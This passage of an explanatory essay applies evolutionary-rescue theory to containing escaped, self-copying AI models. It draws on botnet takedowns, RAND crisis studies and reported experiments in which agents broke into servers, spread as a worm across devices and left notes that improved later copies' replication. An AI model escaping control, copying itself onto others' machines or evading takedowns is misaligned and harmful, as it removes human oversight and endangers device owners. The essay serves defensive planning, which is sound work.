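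No central control can cover open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but one is more practical for models whose weights remain with their developer. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments strengthen the security of model weights, which would make it harder for a complete copy to leave the developer's systems.

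Reducing variety among the copies is less certain to help. It lowers the chance that a few copies are resistant, but if the design they share happens to withstand the takedowns, all of them will.

Defenders would also have to stop new escapes. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that the number of unauthorised copies can grow without limit even if each escaped lineage is dying out, as long as a growing authorised population keeps producing new escapes. A steady rate of escape is enough to prevent extinction. If ten copies escape every day and the escaped population otherwise shrinks by 1% a day, it levels off at 1,000 copies, which keep producing new variants.

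### While the population is large

In the basic model, about half of the successful new variants arise before the original type has lost half its numbers, however fast it declines. That loss takes 69 days at the bladder infection's rate of 1% a day, but one day if takedowns halve the population daily. A fast campaign therefore leaves defenders little time to improvise, so they would need their broadest measures ready when it begins.

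Delaying the campaign also makes rescue more likely. Suppose the chance of rescue would be 1% if takedowns began today, and the population doubles every three and a half days. If takedowns began two weeks later, the population would be 16 times as large and the chance of rescue would be about 15%. The true figure would be higher, because resistant variants can also arise during the two weeks of growth.

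Some of that delay would come from working out what was happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was behind the attack emerged as key to shaping the international response. The exercise tested people's decisions in a fictional crisis, so it is evidence about how officials might respond, not about how AI agents would spread.

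The breadth of the takedowns matters because any machines they miss could shelter original copies, like the pocket that the drug can't reach in the bladder infection. Internet providers might be able to reach many machines at once. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that providers could detect a spreading model because it would send large files between devices that don't normally communicate. They could then quarantine the infected devices. Copies could still survive on the devices of customers whose providers did not take part, so providers would have to agree to act together before an emergency.

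### Near the trough

A small team can make a large difference at the trough if it can find the remaining copies. In the bladder infection example, the average rescued population has about 500 resistant members at its trough, and their number grows by about five a day if each generation lasts a day. A team that removed ten copies a day, half of them resistant, would stop that growth. Once the population has regrown to 10,000, it grows by about 100 a day, and the same team would hardly slow it.

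These figures assume that the last copies are no harder to find than the first, which is unlikely. Defenders could easily mistake a trough for an extinction. If they check 1,000 machines chosen at random from a million and find no rogue copies, as many as 3,000 of the million could still be infected, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Botnets have returned after takedowns that seemed successful. The Emotet malware spread mainly through spam email and installed other criminals' software on infected computers. Investigators identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. In January 2021, police gained access to Emotet's servers and replaced the malware there with their own file. Infected computers downloaded the file during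 a scheduled update. It cut them off from Emotet's operators but did not remove other malware.

Ten months later, another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of Emotet on computers it had already infected, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. Computer Weekly reported that an analyst at the security company Mandiant had warned at the time of the takedown that Emotet could return this way.

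The table combines the Justice Department's total with counts from *Emotet Redux* (2022) by Black Lotus Labs, the security research team of the network company Lumen.

| Period | What the figure covers | Infected computers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Daily average | 40,000 |
| April 2020 to January 2021 | Total over the period | About 1.6 million |
| November 2021 to early March 2022 | Total over the period | About 130,000 |
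| Shortly after 4 March 2022 | Count after a sudden drop | 2,855 |
| Later in March 2022 | Count as numbers rose again | 6,435 |

The two totals are hard to compare because they cover periods of different lengths and come from different investigators. Black Lotus Labs' own counts suggest that in March 2022 Emotet had about a sixth as many active infected computers as in 2019. Its control servers had come back in November 2021, but the number of infected computers did not rise noticeably until mid-January. Anyone who counted only infected computers would have noticed the return about two months late.

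Qakbot, a similar botnet, also returned. In August 2023 the FBI redirected its traffic through government servers and instructed infected computers to download an uninstaller. The FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Police also seized 52 servers, and U.S. Attorney Martin Estrada said this would stop the group from resuming its operations, Courthouse News reported. The botnet was back three months later, according to Jessica Lyons of *The Register*.

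Both networks rebounded because people rebuilt them, not because of natural selection. Emotet's operators changed the encryption method in the new version. The takedowns are also an optimistic guide to how quickly defenders could shrink a rogue AI population. Police could reach hundreds of thousands of computers at once because those computers took instructions from a few servers. Zhou and Freeman point out that a self-copying model would have no central point to shut off.

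### After a rebound

Whether to repeat a measure after a rebound depends on what caused the rebound. If resistant variants spread, repeating the original takedowns would achieve little, because the survivors can grow despite them. If someone restarted the original type from stored files, or new copies escaped, the same takedowns could still shrink the population, but they would have to continue until defenders had cut off the source of new copies.

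Defenders could tell these cases apart by repeating the measure and comparing the results. Suppose a takedown removed 90% of the copies it reached before the trough. If it removes 90% again, the survivors are probably not resistant. If it removes only 20%, adaptation is more likely, although the operators of a human-run network could produce the same result by changing their methods. An indictment announced by the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that after the Qakbot takedown, its operators stopped relying on a botnet and instead flooded companies with spam and tricked their employees. Seizing more botnet servers would have done little to stop those attacks.

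If the survivors are resistant, defenders need a measure that exploits a different weakness. A variant that has learned to hide its network traffic from internet providers might still depend on a security flaw that device makers could fix. In Patil and colleagues' tumour model, the best time to switch is near the trough, and switching slightly late is better than switching much too early. The model is only an analogy for AI, since agents may share ways around a new measure or change their own code in response.

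In the tumour simulations, using two treatments at once usually worked better than switching between them. This is a reason for defenders to combine measures from the start and hold back only those whose side effects are too severe for immediate use.

### Would escaped AI last long enough?

The phases matter only if escaped agents can survive for a while. In *AI Replication*, Rohlf (2024) considered autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. An escaped agent would have to either earn enough money to pay for computing power or break into other people's machines, and no model at the time could hack well enough to break in. Large models also needed specialised processors.

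Rohlf supported this view with the history of computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Early worms could reach more than a tenth of the computers on the internet within hours. Large outbreaks became less common as software became harder to exploit, owners fixed security flaws sooner, and defenders got better at detecting and neutralising worms. The machines on the internet also became more varied, and attackers who knew of a valuable flaw preferred to use it quietly.

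Newer tests have outdated this argument's claims about ability. Air and colleagues' agents broke into deliberately vulnerable servers and installed working models there. Anthropic's researchers then showed that a model can run without a data centre. They split a Google model with 26 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers, or weights) across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, though it produced less than half a token, or word fragment, per second. In a separate evaluation, a model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, which weakens the argument that varied hardware is a strong defence.

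The researchers also released an AI worm into a simulated network of eight devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that one open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could complete individual steps but not the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

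When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones. Passing information from one copy to the next can therefore improve replication without any change to the weights. The test did not measure whether copies with better notes left more descendants, or whether notes could help copies survive takedowns.

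Gregory Kurtzer, the head of the software company CIQ, objected that the worm experiment was set up to succeed. Nolan reports his points that the researchers' software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as evidence that an escape is imminent, but it doesn't show that agents would fail outside the laboratory, where many devices also have weak security. Stanciuc notes that a botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, mostly cheap Android TV boxes.

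Rohlf's point about resources still matters, because a network as large as Kimwolf would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end Nvidia chips. A rogue AI population could be widespread and hard to remove yet have too little computing power to do much. The chance of rescue depends most on how long such a population would last against active defenders, and no test has measured this. In the theory's terms, Rohlf expects the decline rate, r, to be high. If he is right, ordinary security measures might be enough, and drastic ones would harm bystanders for little benefit.

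### The cost of drastic measures

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three last-resort measures against an AI that threatened humanity. He chose measures that the United States could in principle launch alone, at short notice and with global reach. He concluded that none is likely to be a reliable solution.

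The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Each explosion would strongly affect only a limited area, so covering a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield some equipment, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war. In terms of evolutionary rescue, this would be a single cull that left protected pockets of the AI population. It could also destroy the power and communication systems that people would need to find the surviving copies.

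Shutting down the internet would slow copying by both the original agents and resistant variants, which theory suggests would make rescue less likely. But Vermeer stresses that a shutdown would contain a rogue AI without eradicating it. People would have to organise the eradication without the internet, while hospitals, banks and other services struggled to function. The internet also has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is probably impossible without international cooperation.

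Vermeer thinks that specialised AI tools are relatively more likely to work, though they remain speculative. One kind would spread across computers and use up the processing power that a rogue AI needs. As in the biological models, this competition would probably hinder even variants that can withstand takedowns. Another kind would find and delete rogue copies, but Vermeer doubts that such a tool could be capable enough to defeat the rogue AI and still remain under human control. Either kind could become a second population that people have to remove.

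The harm done by a shutdown or a pulse depends little on how many rogue copies are running. If a shutdown harms a billion people when there are 10,000 copies, it harms about as many when there are 1,000, so the harm per copy affected is ten times as great. In theory, it is therefore better to use such a measure early, if it is ever justified. But early on, defenders know least about the threat and may not know whether the population would shrink without the measure.

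This is a strong argument for Vermeer's other two conclusions, that governments should prioritise prevention and agree on their response before a crisis. Advance planning would allow coordinated local and regional measures, such as cutting power to a data centre. He left these out of his assessment because they lack global reach, but he considers them likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy. They would also do far less damage than global ones if the alarm were false.

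### What defenders would need to measure

Defenders would first need to measure how the number of running copies changes each day, using the same counting method each time. Otherwise, they could not tell whether their measures were shrinking the population or only slowing its growth. They would also need separate counts of new escapes, restarts from stored files and copies made by agents already at large, because each requires a different response.

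Counts should also distinguish resistant variants from the original type. In the bladder infection example, half the population is resistant at the average trough, so a detector that recognised only the original type would miss that half and show a steady decline. A slowing decline in the total might give an earlier warning than the upturn, but the bacterial experiments suggest that this sign is unreliable.

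No search would find every rogue copy, so defenders would need to estimate how many they miss. They could place harmless test programs on volunteers' machines and see how many the search detects. If it found 80 of 100 test programs and 40 rogue copies, the best estimate would be about 50 rogue copies in total. That estimate would be too low if rogue copies were harder to detect than the test programs.

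Developers can search their own records more thoroughly. After an incident during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and its Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by the first scan. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. No developer has comparable records for an open-weight model running on other people's devices.

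Before declaring success, defenders would also need to know how quickly missed copies could multiply. If copies doubled every three days, one could become 1,000 in a month. In the slower bladder infection example, a lineage that survives its early losses takes about 300 days on average to reach that size. A six-month wait would be ample in the first case but too short in the second. It would also have been too short for Emotet, which returned after ten months.
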